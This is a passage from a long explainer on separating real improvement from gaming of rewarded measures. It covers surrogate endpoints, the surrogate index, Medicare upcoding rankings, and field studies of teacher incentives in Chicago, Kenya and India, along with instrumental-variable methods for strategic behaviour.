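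| Change in skill | Points from gaming | Rise in score |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | 0 | 10 |
| +4 | 6 | 10 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| −5 | 15 | 10 |

In the last row, applicants spend their evenings hunting for leaked questions instead of programming. The employer's data are the same in every row, however many applicants it tests. If gaming never lowers a score, skill rose by at most 10 points, but it may have fallen by any amount the scale allows.

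The perfect match between scores and skill before the reward doesn't help either, because nobody was gaming then. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* also treats a proxy as the goal plus a discrepancy, and observes that in real settings we have access to neither part. It suggests combining several proxies for the same goal. Combining them works well against bad luck, since an applicant who is tired for one test may be fresh for the next. It works less well against gaming, because the friend can help with every test that counts. (Field studies often rely on a second measure that carries no reward, which nobody has a reason to game.)

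### When the proxy rises and the outcome falls

A designer might argue that the reward raises the proxy and the proxy raises the outcome, so the reward must raise the outcome. Medical researchers reason similarly when they can't wait for the outcome and measure a *surrogate* instead, such as the size of a tumour rather than the patient's survival.

This reasoning has led to deaths. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug for ventricular arrhythmias, heartbeat disturbances that often accompany death from heart disease. The drug reduced arrhythmias and was approved, but later trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death. *Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) named this the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment raises the surrogate and the surrogate raises the outcome, but the treatment still lowers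 the outcome.

The paradox can arise without any gaming. Suppose 60 of every 100 programmers have free time and the other 40 are studying for exams. Contributing to open-source projects raises the skill of those with free time by 10 points but lowers the students' skill by 5, because they neglect their courses. The average effect is therefore 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4 points.

The people with free time already contribute, and the students don't. A reward persuades 30 of the 40 students to start. The share of people who contribute rises from 60% to 90%, but each student who starts loses 5 points of skill, so average skill falls by 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points. An employer that multiplied the reward's average effect on contributing by the average effect of contributing on skill would have expected a gain of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points.

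Chen and colleagues show that three established criteria for a good surrogate don't exclude the paradox. The example meets two of them. The reward affects skill only through contributions, which makes contributions a *strong* surrogate. Anyone whose contributions stay the same also keeps the same skill, so contributions are a *principal* surrogate too.

The other criterion, from the statistician Ross Prentice, requires that, among people with the same value of the surrogate, those who received the treatment have the same outcomes as those who didn't. A surrogate can meet this criterion and still mislead. Suppose that without the reward, half of applicants have low test scores, a quarter have medium scores and a quarter have high scores. With or without the reward, average skill is 10 among low scorers, 30 among medium scorers and 20 among high scorers. Scores and skill are positively correlated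 without the reward. But if the reward moves everyone with a medium score up to a high one, perhaps through weeks of drill, average skill across all applicants falls from 17.5 to 15.

Prentice's criterion also does not account for confounders that affect both the surrogate and the outcome, as *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out.

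Chen and colleagues conclude that the signs of the two effects can't predict the sign of the third. They propose the notion of a *consistent* surrogate, one that avoids the paradox, and discuss when a strong surrogate is consistent. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele turned the problem into three questions, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists:

- Might the treatment harm the outcome directly, without going through the surrogate?
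- Might the surrogate and the outcome go together only because of a confounder?
- Might the treatment change the surrogate for different people from those whose outcome depends on it?

The programmers with free time and the students are examples of the third, and a school that drops project work to prepare for a test is an example of the first. If better test preparation adds 3 points to pupils' actual knowledge and losing the projects takes away 5, their knowledge falls by 2 points while their marks rise.

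"Probably not" is the best answer anyone can give to these questions, and it rests on judgment. There are also formal conditions. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) states three, from work by Parast and co-authors, that together rule out the paradox. For the employer they amount to this:

1. Applicants with higher scores are more likely to exceed any given level of skill.
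2. The reward makes applicants more likely to exceed any given score.
3. Applicants with a given score are at least as skilled under the reward as without it.

To see why these conditions are enough, imagine giving each rewarded applicant the average skill of unrewarded applicants with the same score. The third condition ensures that this doesn't overstate the rewarded group's skill. The first two ensure that the resulting average is at least as high as the unrewarded group's. So the reward can't have lowered average skill.

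The third condition assumes that gaming doesn't lower the skill a score of 70 indicates, which is what the employer wanted to find out. An applicant who scores 70 without the reward has a skill of 70, but one who scores 70 with it may have a skill of 60 and a friend who helped her. The employer can check the second condition from its own experiment, but it can't check the other two because they involve skill, which it never measures. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) proposes conditions that researchers can test on observed data, but these help only where someone has recorded the outcome.

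### Forecasting the outcome from several surrogates

Sometimes a designer's experiment doesn't measure the outcome, but other records do. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) combines an experiment that recorded only surrogates with older records that contain both the surrogates and the outcome.

One of their examples is class size. An experiment can measure how small classes affect maths and reading scores long before anyone knows whether the pupils will finish high school. Suppose that, in the older records, the chance of finishing is 2 percentage points higher for each extra point in maths and 1 percentage point higher for each extra point in reading. If small classes raise maths scores by 3 points and reading scores by 2, the forecast is that they raise the chance of finishing by 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 percentage points. The *surrogate index* is the outcome predicted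 from a person's surrogates using the older records, and the forecast is the treatment's average effect on that index.

The forecast is correct under three assumptions. The treatment must be as good as random once the analyst has adjusted for recorded background characteristics. The surrogates together must meet Prentice's criterion. And people with the same surrogates and background characteristics must have the same distribution of outcomes in the experiment as in the older records, an assumption Athey and colleagues call *comparability*. They prove that the analyst cannot test these assumptions with the two data sets alone, because any data would be compatible with them.

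Athey and colleagues tested the surrogate index on a programme whose long-term effect was already known. GAIN was a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. A randomised trial in Riverside found that it raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. The surrogate index estimated this effect at 6.1 points, using only the first six quarters of data from Riverside and the full records from three other places. The programme's effect faded over time, so the average over those six quarters alone was higher, at 11.7 points.

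The forecast is impressive, but early employment is part of the nine-year average that the method had to predict. A coding test score can differ from skill much more. Athey and colleagues also describe a case closer to the employer's. In records of informative advertisements, people who click are more likely to buy. If a company then uses clicks to judge a click-bait advertisement, it will expect sales from people who have no interest in the product. Similarly, a reward can give people a way to raise their test scores that was rare or absent in the older records.

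Using more surrogates reduces the problem if the new treatment doesn't affect them all in this way. Athey and colleagues suggest adding the time people spend on the website, and using several tests to judge a programme that targets one of them. *Long-term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) uses many more short-term measures, each a noisy reading of some hidden state, such as a customer's satisfaction. The method assumes that the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through that state. Rewarding the measures themselves could raise them without changing the hidden state.

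Athey and colleagues show that if the outcome has no upper or lower limit, the forecast's error has none either. A limit on the difference in outcomes between treated and untreated people with the same surrogates also limits the error. For example, suppose the employer is sure that applicants with a given score are at most 4 points less skilled under the reward than without it. Then at least 6 of the 10 points in its experiment are improvement. Fan, Manzanares and colleagues (2026), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach*, derive the range of possible effects when the surrogates may not meet Prentice's criterion. But an employer that has never measured skill under the reward would be guessing the 4-point limit.

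### Insurers that report their own members' illnesses

The American government pays private health insurers according to the diagnoses they report for their members. The money is meant for the members' care, but an insurer can get more of it by reporting illnesses its members don't have, an illegal practice known as *upcoding*. *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that upcoding costs taxpayers over $12 billion a year. The government sees only the reported diagnosis rate, which is the true rate plus upcoding.

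Chang and colleagues ask which insurers game most. They assume that insurer p, whose members have a true diagnosis rate d*, chooses the reported rate d that maximises

R(d) − λₚ c(d − d*).

R is the payment and c is the cost of departing from the truth, such as the work of producing evidence and the risk of penalties. The insurer's *gaming deterrence parameter*, λₚ, multiplies this cost, so an insurer with a low λₚ is more willing to game.

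At the insurer's best choice, reporting slightly more would bring in as much as it costs. Writing R′ and c′ for the slopes of the two functions, this means R′(d) = λc′(d − d*), or

λ = R′(d) / c′(d − d*).

The government knows the reported rate d but not the true rate d*, which could be anywhere from zero to d. If d* is zero, every reported diagnosis is false and λ is at its lowest, R′(d)/c′(d). As d* approaches d, fewer of the reported diagnoses are false and λ grows without limit. The reported rate therefore gives a lower bound on λ but no upper bound.

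Chang and colleagues use an example to show how misleading the bound can be. They set R(d) = d and make the cost the square of the departure from the truth, d − d*. The formula for λ becomes 1/(2(d − d*)), so an insurer overstates its rate by 1/(2λ).

| | Insurer 1 | Insurer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence, λ | 10 | 30 |
| True diagnosis rate | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Overstatement, 1/(2λ) | 0.05 | 0.017 |
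| Reported rate | 0.10 | 0.137 |
| Lower bound on λ | 5 | 3.66 |

Half of the first insurer's reported diagnoses are false, compared with about an eighth of the second's. Yet the second insurer's bound is lower, so a government that ranked insurers by their bounds would investigate the wrong one first, penalising it for having sicker members.

Some knowledge of the true rate would help. If doctors could establish that between 3% and 6% of the first insurer's members have the illness, that insurer's λ would have to lie between 7.1 and 12.5. But this calculation also requires the exact cost function, and Chang and colleagues doubt that anyone knows it for upcoding, because penalties are so rare.

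### Comparing insurers on the same patients

Chang and colleagues therefore settle for a ranking. They prove that if two insurers had the same patients, the one with the lower λ would report the higher rate. In the example, the second insurer would report 0.05 + 0.017 = 0.067 for the first insurer's members, compared with the 0.10 that the first insurer reports. The first insurer would report 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17 for the second insurer's members, compared with the 0.137 that the second insurer reports. Either comparison correctly shows that the first insurer has the lower λ.

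Data can sometimes identify a counterfactual average, such as what an insurer would have reported, on average, for another insurer's members. Here the insurer is the treatment, and its report is the result. If one insurer reports diabetes for 15% of its 70-year-old men with high blood pressure and another for 10% of theirs, the difference isn't due to age, sex or blood pressure. An analyst makes such comparisons for every kind of patient, averages them, and ranks the insurers by their averages.

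The comparison requires several assumptions. The records must contain every characteristic that affects both a person's choice of insurer and the diagnosis they would receive. Each kind of patient must have some chance of being with each insurer. The insurers must have the same payment function and, apart from λ, the same cost function. Payment must always rise with the number of diagnoses, but not at an increasing rate, while the cost of overstatement must rise at an increasing rate. The true rate must depend only on the patients' recorded characteristics, and any gap between the true and reported rates must be due to gaming.

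Chang and colleagues first tried the method on simulated data, with 20 agents and 500 patients each. In the hardest settings, the agents that gamed least had much sicker patients, as in the example. In one such setting, seven audits using their best method found 86% of the five worst offenders on average. A method that flags unusual records found 52%, and picking seven agents at random would find 35%.

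They also calculated the share of the five worst agents that an auditor would catch for each possible number of audits, then averaged those shares. In the most difficult setting, the best causal method scored 0.84 and random choice scored 0.47. Auditing the agents with the highest reported rates scored 0.30, worse than random choice. When all agents had similar patients, the search for unusual records scored 0.65, slightly better than the causal method's 0.61.

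These results show that the comparison can work when its assumptions hold. Chang and colleagues built those assumptions into the simulation by recording every relevant characteristic and making gaming the only source of overstatement, so the results are not evidence that the assumptions hold for real insurers.

The study of real data is much weaker. Claims from private insurers aren't widely available, so Chang and colleagues used claims from the part of Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, that pays doctors and hospitals for each service. They checked which of 37,893 people with a claim in 2018 had a diagnosis of uncomplicated diabetes in 2019. They treated the states and the District of Columbia as the "agents", although states don't diagnose patients or submit claims.

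Nobody knows the true ranking of the states. Chang and colleagues compared their ranking with 104 statistics about each state's health care, and four of the five strongest positive correlations involved for-profit providers, which researchers already suspected of upcoding more. But the correlations were modest, from 0.22 to 0.29, and only one of the five had a p-value below 0.05. With 104 statistics, chance alone would produce about five such p-values. Chang and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and note that many of the correlations aren't statistically significant.

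Another problem is that the patients' recorded characteristics included their 2018 diagnoses, which the method assumes are true. If providers in some state were already upcoding in 2018, their patients look sicker than they are. The analysis then compares them with people elsewhere who really are that sick, and so counts some of the upcoding as real illness.

### Is every difference gaming?

The assumption that all differences are due to gaming can be wrong even if the records are perfect. Suppose two honest insurers have identical members, 12% of whom have diabetes. The first pays for every member to have a blood test and reports 12%. The second rarely tests anyone and reports 8%. The method ranks the first insurer as the worse offender, although it has reported only true diagnoses and its members get better care. Chang and colleagues' model cannot represent the second insurer, because they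 assume that nobody reports less than the truth.

Prevention causes a similar error. An insurer that helps its members lose weight may lower their true rate of diabetes from 12% to 9%. If it upcodes by 2 points, it reports 11%. The method then ranks it as less prone to gaming than an honest insurer that does no prevention and reports 12%.

Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore differences in the quality of care, and that these differences could explain their Medicare results. This matters to a designer who wants to separate improvement from gaming, because the model excludes improvement from the start by assuming that an insurer can't affect its members' true rate. An education ministry could make the same calculation with exam results, comparing schools on similar pupils. It might conclude that the top school teaches best, whereas under Chang and colleagues' assumption that school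 would be the one that cheats most. The ministry couldn't tell from the exam results which interpretation is right.

The government can still use a ranking to decide which insurers to audit first. An auditor who checks medical records measures the true outcome, at least for a sample of patients. In the two-insurer example, if an audit found that half of the first insurer's diagnoses were false, that insurer's true rate would be 0.05 and, under the assumed cost function, its λ would be exactly 10. Chang and colleagues also recommend a trial period in which officials can see the ranking but don't act on it, because a false accusation can seriously harm those least able to answer it.

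An audit of reported diagnoses would clear both the insurer that tests everybody and the one that tests hardly anyone, because all the diagnoses they reported are true. To find the 4% of members whose diabetes the second insurer missed, the government would have to examine people with no diagnosis on record.

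## How have field studies told improvement from gaming?

When the employer rewarded applicants for their scores on the take-home coding test, scores rose by 10 points, and nobody could tell how much of the rise was skill. Suppose the employer now gives a second, supervised test in its office to random samples of two groups, applicants whose first score counted and applicants whose first score didn't, and promises that the result won't affect hiring. The first group scores 4 points higher than the second. Skill therefore rose by 4 points, and the other 6 came from gaming.

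In most field studies of the problem, some people are offered a reward and others are not, ideally at random. Researchers then measure the outcome again with a test, an audit or a later result that carries no reward. Suppose the first score is Y + G, where Y is the true outcome and G is the points from gaming, and the second is Y + E, where E is error. The reward changes the average first score by the average improvement in Y plus the average change in G, and the average second score by the same improvement plus the average change in E. The change in the second score therefore equals the average improvement if the reward doesn't change the average error.

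If the second test has the same format as the first, applicants who have learned tricks for multiple-choice questions will use them again, and the employer will mistake the tricks for skill. The employer will also mistake real learning for gaming if applicants have learned a programming language that the second test leaves out. People also try less hard when a test doesn't count, so it is better to compare the two groups on the second test than to compare each applicant's second score with her first. The drop in effort doesn't distort the comparison between groups if it is the same in both.

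### The same test again, under guard

The second measure can be another version of the rewarded test, given under conditions that make cheating difficult. The best-known example comes from Chicago, where in 1996 the public schools attached consequences to scores on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice test. Schools where fewer than 15% of pupils reached the national norm in reading went on probation, and their staff could lose their jobs. Pupils in third, sixth and eighth grade needed minimum scores in reading and maths to move up a grade.

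Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for teachers and administrators who had changed pupils' answers. Their method flags a classroom if its scores jump one year and stall or drop the next, and its answer sheets also show odd patterns, such as many pupils sharing an identical block of answers or missing easy questions but getting hard ones right. They estimate that serious cheating took place in at least 4 to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. The true figure may be higher, because the method misses many cases. When they altered six answers for half of a class themselves, it caught little more than half of the crude alterations and about a third of the subtle ones.

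In 2002 Arne Duncan, the head of the Chicago schools, invited the economists Jacob and Levitt to choose about 120 classrooms for retesting, to check their estimate of cheating based on odd answer patterns. Specially trained staff gave a different version of the test three to four weeks after the first and guarded the answer sheets closely (Jacob and Levitt 2002, *Catching Cheating Teachers*). Some of the classrooms had both large gains and suspicious answers. Others had suspicious answers without large gains, which might mean that the teacher had cheated to hide poor teaching. For comparison, the retest also included classrooms with large gains and ordinary answers, and some classrooms chosen at random.

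The 2003 published version of *Rotten Apples* reports results as gains since spring 2001. The average Chicago classroom gained 14.3 points in reading and 16.9 in maths on the first test.

| Classrooms | Reading gain, first test | Reading gain, retest | Maths gain, first test | Maths gain, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains, suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
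| Large gains, ordinary answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |

The randomly selected classrooms, with the two subjects combined, fell 2.3 points, from 14.5 to 12.2. Without this comparison, the falls in the table would be hard to interpret. The district's accountability chief told The Chicago Reporter that pupils rarely do as well on a retest, which doesn't count for them. A drop the size of the random classrooms' would still leave roughly 14 of the 16.2 points that the most suspicious classrooms lost in reading unexplained.

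The second row is perhaps more worrying for a designer. These classrooms looked about average on the first test, but the retest showed that their pupils had gained only about half as much as a typical class gains in a year.

A later result can also distinguish improvement from gaming, even if somebody else is rewarded for it. Next year's teacher wants high scores too, but has no reason to protect the gains that this year's teacher reported. Jacob and Levitt found that, among the tenth of classrooms with the largest reading gains, pupils in the half with the least suspicious answers kept 81% of their extra gain a year later. Pupils in classrooms that had probably cheated lost most of theirs.

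Cheating also rose where the pressure was greatest. *Rotten Apples* estimates that in a classroom one standard deviation below the average in past achievement, the probation policy raised the chance of cheating by 0.43 percentage points and the new promotion rule raised it by about 0.65 points. The base rate was 1.1% for any one test. Cheating did not change significantly in stronger classrooms.

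If a class keeps its gains on a retest with another version of the Iowa test, though, that shows only that the teacher didn't fake them. The teacher may still have produced them by spending the year drilling pupils on the kinds of question on the Iowa test.

### A different test of the same subject

To catch drilling, researchers need a test that the drill doesn't fit. Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, used one to study Chicago's policy as a whole. The city had introduced the policy everywhere at once, so he had no randomly chosen control group. He compared scores with their earlier trend, and with scores in other large Midwestern cities that had no comparable policy. Relative to those cities, the policy raised scores on the Iowa test by about 0.35 standard deviations in maths and 0.25 in reading. (A rise of 0.1 would take a pupil from the middle of the distribution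 to about the 54th percentile.)

Chicago pupils also took a state test, the Illinois Goals Assessment Program, which didn't affect promotion or probation. Their scores on it had been catching up with those in other Illinois cities before the policy, and did not jump when the policy began. After allowing for earlier trends, Jacob estimates a slightly negative effect.

He then examined individual questions, using years in which pupils took the same form of the Iowa test. The share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic maths questions but only 1.7 on more complex ones. Pupils improved most on sums with fractions, by 5.7 points, and hardly at all on word problems with several steps. In reading, the gains varied little by type of question, but correct answers rose by 3.6 points in the first fifth of the test and 6.7 in the last fifth. Pupils seem to have concentrated for longer,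 which raises scores without improving reading ability.

Whether the rest was gaming depends on what Y is. A child who can now add fractions has learned something, and a designer who wants children to do arithmetic should count that as improvement. The state test had fewer straight computation questions, so it could easily miss that gain. Jacob therefore says that how one judges the policy depends on how one values these skills and whether one believes that other skills declined.

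The state test has another weakness as a second measure, because schools had once been under pressure to do well on it. Jacob notes that before 1995, when local newspapers ran long articles comparing schools' results, schools may have treated it as the important exam. If teachers had been preparing pupils for it and then switched to preparing them for the Iowa test, state scores would fall behind their trend even if pupils knew as much as before. A second measure that people once gamed can therefore make a reward look worse than it is.

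A randomised trial with a purpose-made second test avoids that. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) studied 100 primary schools in western Kenya. In 1998 a Dutch charity began a two-year programme that offered prizes to teachers in 50 of the schools, chosen at random. Schools competed on their pupils' average scores in government exams, and teachers in the 24 winning schools received goods such as a suit or a tea set, worth 21 to 43% of a month's salary. The charity also gave pupils its own free exams, which did not count towards the prizes.

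In the second year, scores on the government exams were about 0.14 standard deviations higher in the prize schools, while the estimated effect on the charity's exams was −0.02. This suggests that the prizes raised government exam scores without increasing what students learned.

The data support a weaker claim, because the second estimate has a standard error of 0.064 and is compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.14 to a gain of about 0.11. Glewwe and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the two exams is not statistically significant either. The charity had also changed its exam. In the first year, when it was multiple choice like the government's, both exams showed the same small and uncertain gain of about 0.05. In the second year it was mostly fill-in-the-blank questions, so the two exams differed in format as well as in what depended on them.

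After the change of format, the second-year English exam still had four fairly hard multiple-choice questions, along with 70 fill-in-the-blank questions. Pupils in the prize schools did 3.6 percentage points better on the multiple-choice questions and 2.2 points better on the others, a significant difference between the two gains. They were also more likely to get at least one of the four right, as you would expect if someone had taught them to guess rather than leave a question blank.

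A trial in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh came out differently. Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, studied bonuses for teachers in government-run rural primary schools. Marginal Revolution's *Teacher Performance Pay* (2009), a blog post about their working paper, puts the sample at 500 schools with about 55,000 pupils. Some schools received bonuses for individual teachers, some received bonuses for the whole staff, others received an unconditional extra teacher or grant, and the rest served as controls. *Teacher Incentives in Developing Countries*, an earlier draft of the study, reports an average bonus of 3% of annual pay and gains of 0.19 standard deviations in maths and 0.12 in language.

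The researchers included both mechanical questions and questions designed to test understanding, and pupils in the bonus schools did better on both. They also did better in subjects for which teachers earned no bonus. Muralidharan and Sundararaman conclude that pupils had really learned more. The bonus schools also outperformed schools that received other resources of similar value, so the gain didn't come just from spending more money.

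Glewwe and colleagues are more cautious about these results because exam technique could have helped pupils with the unfamiliar questions that were multiple choice, and with the other subjects. Their objection is fair, but it applies less to questions where pupils had to write an answer.

Scores in unrewarded subjects are a good check on whether teachers neglect whatever earns them nothing, as multitask theory warns they might. This is slightly different from what the conceptual questions test. Flat science scores would not have shown that the gains in maths were fake. In Chicago, science and social studies scores also rose after 1996, but Jacob found that the gains in maths and reading were two to four times as large.

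### Watching what people do

A designer can also look at how people raised the measure. In Kenya, the charity wanted to stop schools from letting pupils drop out, so its prize formula counted every pupil enrolled at the start and gave a very low score to those who missed the exam. Teachers persuaded more of the enrolled pupils to sit the exam, but the dropout rate didn't change.

Glewwe and colleagues calculate how much this contributed. An absent pupil received 15 marks in each of six subjects and 0 in the seventh, an average of about 13. A pupil who sat the exams averaged 38. With a standard deviation of 12.2 marks, each pupil who turned up instead of staying away was worth about 2.06 standard deviations. Participation rose by 7 percentage points, which adds

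0.07 × 2.06 = 0.144

to the school's score. Higher marks added another 0.080, because marks rose by 0.136 standard deviations and 59% of pupils sat the exams. The total of 0.224 is close to the 0.215 that the researchers measured, and almost two thirds of it is attendance on exam day.

The teachers' working habits were consistent with this pattern. On unannounced visits, researchers found about a fifth of teachers absent in both prize schools and comparison schools. Headmasters in the prize schools were 7.4 percentage points more likely to report exam preparation sessions. Asking the people being rewarded is evidently a poor second measure. Three quarters of the teachers interviewed said they had set more homework because of the programme, but pupils in prize schools and comparison schools reported the same amount.

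Attendance is not a substitute for the outcome, however. Glewwe and colleagues note that teachers in the Indian trial didn't come to school more often either, and also held more preparation sessions, yet their pupils did better on the conceptual questions. *Teacher Incentives and Attendance* (2022), by contrast, reports on an experiment in Tanzania that rewarded early-grade teachers for test results but not for attendance, and found that they still spent more time in class and teaching. That is encouraging, since the teachers had no financial reason to fake it, but it doesn't show whether the pupils learned more.

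People can also change who gets measured. Jacob found that by 1998 Chicago's policy had raised the share of pupils in special education, whose scores often didn't count, by 1 to 3 percentage points. The increase was concentrated in the lowest-achieving schools. Schools also held more pupils back in grades the promotion rule didn't cover, which gave weak pupils an extra year before the test that mattered. Retention doubled in second grade. Retesting the pupils who sat the exam would miss both responses, because they affect pupils who didn't sit it.

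Outside schools, an employer may already record the outcome it cares about but reward something else. Gubler, Larkin and Pierce (2016) studied an attendance award at one of five industrial laundries owned by the same company. Workers became more punctual, though mainly while they were still eligible for the award. But the laundry also recorded productivity, which didn't affect eligibility, and workers who had been reliable before the award became less productive. The researchers attribute this to a loss of motivation caused by rewarding these workers for something they already did. A manager who looked only at attendance would have judged the award a success.

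The company didn't choose the laundry at random, so the comparison with its other four plants assumes that their productivity is a good guide to what would have happened at the laundry without the award. Productivity records can show that diligent workers slowed down, but not whether resentment was the reason, so the explanation is less certain than the finding.

### Measuring what it costs to change

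All of these studies measured what happened to the outcome. A designer also needs to know in advance how hard each behaviour is to change, which Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight measured in an experiment in Kenya. They gave people a smartphone app that recorded how they used their phones, and paid them according to randomly assigned decision rules that rewarded different behaviours. This let the researchers see how much a given payment changed each behaviour.

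If changing a behaviour by an amount a costs ca²/2 and the rule pays b per unit, people choose a = b/c as their best response. When a payment of 10 shillings per unit moves one behaviour by 5 units and another by 1, the values of c are 2 and 10, so the second behaviour is five times as hard to change. The researchers then built rules that took these costs into account. Once people responded, those rules led to better decisions than rules from standard machine learning, which does not account for the response.

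The experiment thus identified part of what was missing in the example with one causal model and three cost functions, but it didn't identify improvement. The researchers wanted to classify people correctly by characteristics they treated as fixed, as a lender might use phone records to judge who has a high income. They therefore counted any change in behaviour as manipulation. If a market trader started calling more of her customers because the app paid for calls, and her sales went up, the experiment would show that calls are easy to change. A designer using that result would give calls less weight, even though they had done her some good. To find the improvement, the researchers would have had to measure her income again and compare it with the income of people whose rule paid for something else.

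### Why did some rewards work?

The Kenya and India trials are natural to compare because both assigned rewards to teachers at random and both used questions that teachers hadn't prepared for. Glewwe and colleagues list several possible reasons for the different results, but few have been tested directly.

The prizes in Kenya went to whole schools, so a teacher might have relied on colleagues to do the work. The Indian trial tested whether this matters by randomly assigning group and individual bonuses. Muralidharan and Sundararaman found that the two did equally well in the first year and that individual bonuses did better in the second. Paying individuals therefore probably helps, but group rewards can raise scores too, so the group design alone is unlikely to explain the Kenyan result. Two Israeli programmes that Glewwe and colleagues cite suggest a similar advantage for individual rewards,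 but the individual programme also had much larger prizes, and neither study was an experiment.

The size of the reward is a possible explanation, but a weaker one than it looks. A Kenyan prize was worth about 2 to 4% of a year's pay, similar to the average Indian bonus of 3%. But only about half of the Kenyan schools won anything, so the average teacher there could expect a little over 1%. Neither trial varied the amount, and a larger prize might also have produced more cheating.

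Another possibility is that the Kenyan scheme offered an unusually easy way to win. Getting an absent pupil into the exam room was worth 25 marks, far more than a teacher could hope to add by teaching that pupil better. This fits the calculation above, and also Kleinberg and Raghavan's result that a reward can't bring about an activity when something that takes less effort raises every measure as much. But no school in the trial had a formula without this feature, so nobody knows whether teachers under such a formula would have taught more or only drilled more. Glewwe and colleagues say a design without the extra exam-taking might have done better.

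The programme in Kenya was also explicitly temporary, so teachers had less reason to invest in lasting knowledge. After it ended, the prize schools' advantage on the formula disappeared, and their remaining advantage on the exams was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. To test this explanation, researchers would need to run a trial in which they told randomly chosen schools that the reward was permanent. Teachers' training also differed between the countries and may matter, but almost everything else differed too, so comparing the countries can't isolate its effect.

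Part of the disagreement may also be noise. The Kenyan estimate is consistent with a gain of up to 0.11 standard deviations on the unrewarded exam, close to the gain of 0.12 in language that the Indian draft reports on the rewarded one.

*Pay by Design*, which compares several ways of turning pupils' results into teachers' pay, observes that there is little evidence on whether the schemes that look best in theory outperform simpler ones. It names the Indian trial among a few exceptions. The second measure can show a designer whether a particular reward worked, but learning why requires randomising the feature of the reward that is supposed to matter. Among these trials, only the Indian one did that, by randomly assigning individual or group bonuses.

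## Can a designer learn the causal effects by varying the scoring rule?

Suppose the employer measures every applicant's skill with the supervised coding test. It randomly splits people who plan to apply next year into three groups. It tells the first group that contributions won't count, the second that they will carry a low weight, and the third that they will carry a high weight. A year later the groups average 50, 52 and 51 points on the test. The low weight therefore raised average skill by 2 points and the high weight by 1.

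Each of these differences is I(f) for that rule, because the group with no reward shows how skilled the others would have been without one. The employer has to measure skill itself, since a test that people can game wouldn't show how much they improved, but it doesn't need a causal graph, a cost function, or any idea of what the applicants did.

Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020) point out in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* that a designer who publishes a rule and observes the response is carrying out an intervention. Miller and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out learning causal effects this way, because it concerns a designer who has only records and a cost function.

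The employer has still learned about only two weights. Knowing how open-source contributions affect skill would help it predict the effect of other rules, or of giving people a free afternoon a week for open-source work.

### The scoring rule as an instrument

An *instrumental variable*, or instrument, is something that changes a cause and has no other connection with the outcome. Economists use instruments when a confounder makes direct comparisons misleading. *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (Harris, Ngo and colleagues, 2021) shows that a scoring rule can be an instrument.

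Here is their model with a single feature. Without a reward, an applicant would make B contributions. A unit of effort adds e contributions, and an amount of effort a costs her a²/2. If each contribution earns w points, she maximises w(B + ea) − a²/2. She therefore chooses a = ew and ends up with

X = B + e²w.

Her skill is Y = βX + O, where β is the effect of a contribution and O is everything else that affects her skill. B, e and O vary between applicants and may be related. For instance, somebody who loves programming has a high B and a high O, so an ordinary regression of skill on contributions gets β wrong.

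Now compare two groups with weights w₀ and w₁. The employer assigned the weights at random, so B, e and O have the same distribution in both groups, and the averages differ by

change in X = E[e²](w₁ − w₀) and change in Y = βE[e²](w₁ − w₀).

Dividing the change in Y by the change in X gives β. The love of programming has cancelled out, although nobody measured it.

Suppose the higher weight raises contributions by 1.0 and skill by 0.4. The effect of one contribution on skill is then 0.4. Within each group, however, each additional contribution is associated with 0.9 more skill on average, so a plain regression gives 0.9. The extra 0.5 comes from the confounder. An employer that relied on the regression would expect more than twice the actual improvement.

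The calculation depends on three conditions:

- **Relevance:** the rule changes the feature.
- **Independence:** the rule is unrelated to the applicants' own characteristics, B, e and O.
- **Exclusion:** the rule affects skill only through the measured features.

The employer can check relevance in its data, and random assignment guarantees independence. Harris and colleagues also allow a designer to use past changes in its rule instead of running an experiment, but the designer must then assume independence. That assumption fails if the employer raised the weight on contributions in the same year that universities started teaching open-source development, because that year's applicants would have differed even without the rule change.

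With several features, the employer needs to change the rule in several ways. Suppose a reward for contributions raises contributions by 1, coding courses by 0.5 and skill by 0.5. If a contribution adds β₁ to skill and a course adds β₂, then β₁ + 0.5β₂ = 0.5, which has many solutions. Suppose also that a reward for courses raises contributions by 0.5, courses by 1 and skill by 0.4. Then 0.5β₁ + β₂ = 0.4, and the two equations together have one solution, β₁ = 0.4 and β₂ = 0.2. *Two-stage least squares*, the method that Harris and colleagues use, does this calculation with as many rules and features as the designer has.

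They tested the method on simulated university admissions. Using real records of 1,000 students, they simulated applicants from advantaged and disadvantaged backgrounds and set the true effect of SAT scores on college grades to zero. A plain regression gave an effect of about 0.05 of a grade point per 100 extra SAT points. The instrumental estimate approached zero as the number of applicants grew. The simulated data met all three conditions, so this result doesn't show whether data from real applicants would.

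### Study that nobody recorded

Exclusion is the hardest condition to believe. Suppose the higher weight also leads applicants to read books about software design, and this reading, which the employer doesn't record, adds 0.1 to their skill. Contributions still rise by 1.0, but skill rises by 0.5 instead of 0.4, so the ratio is 0.5 instead of 0.4.

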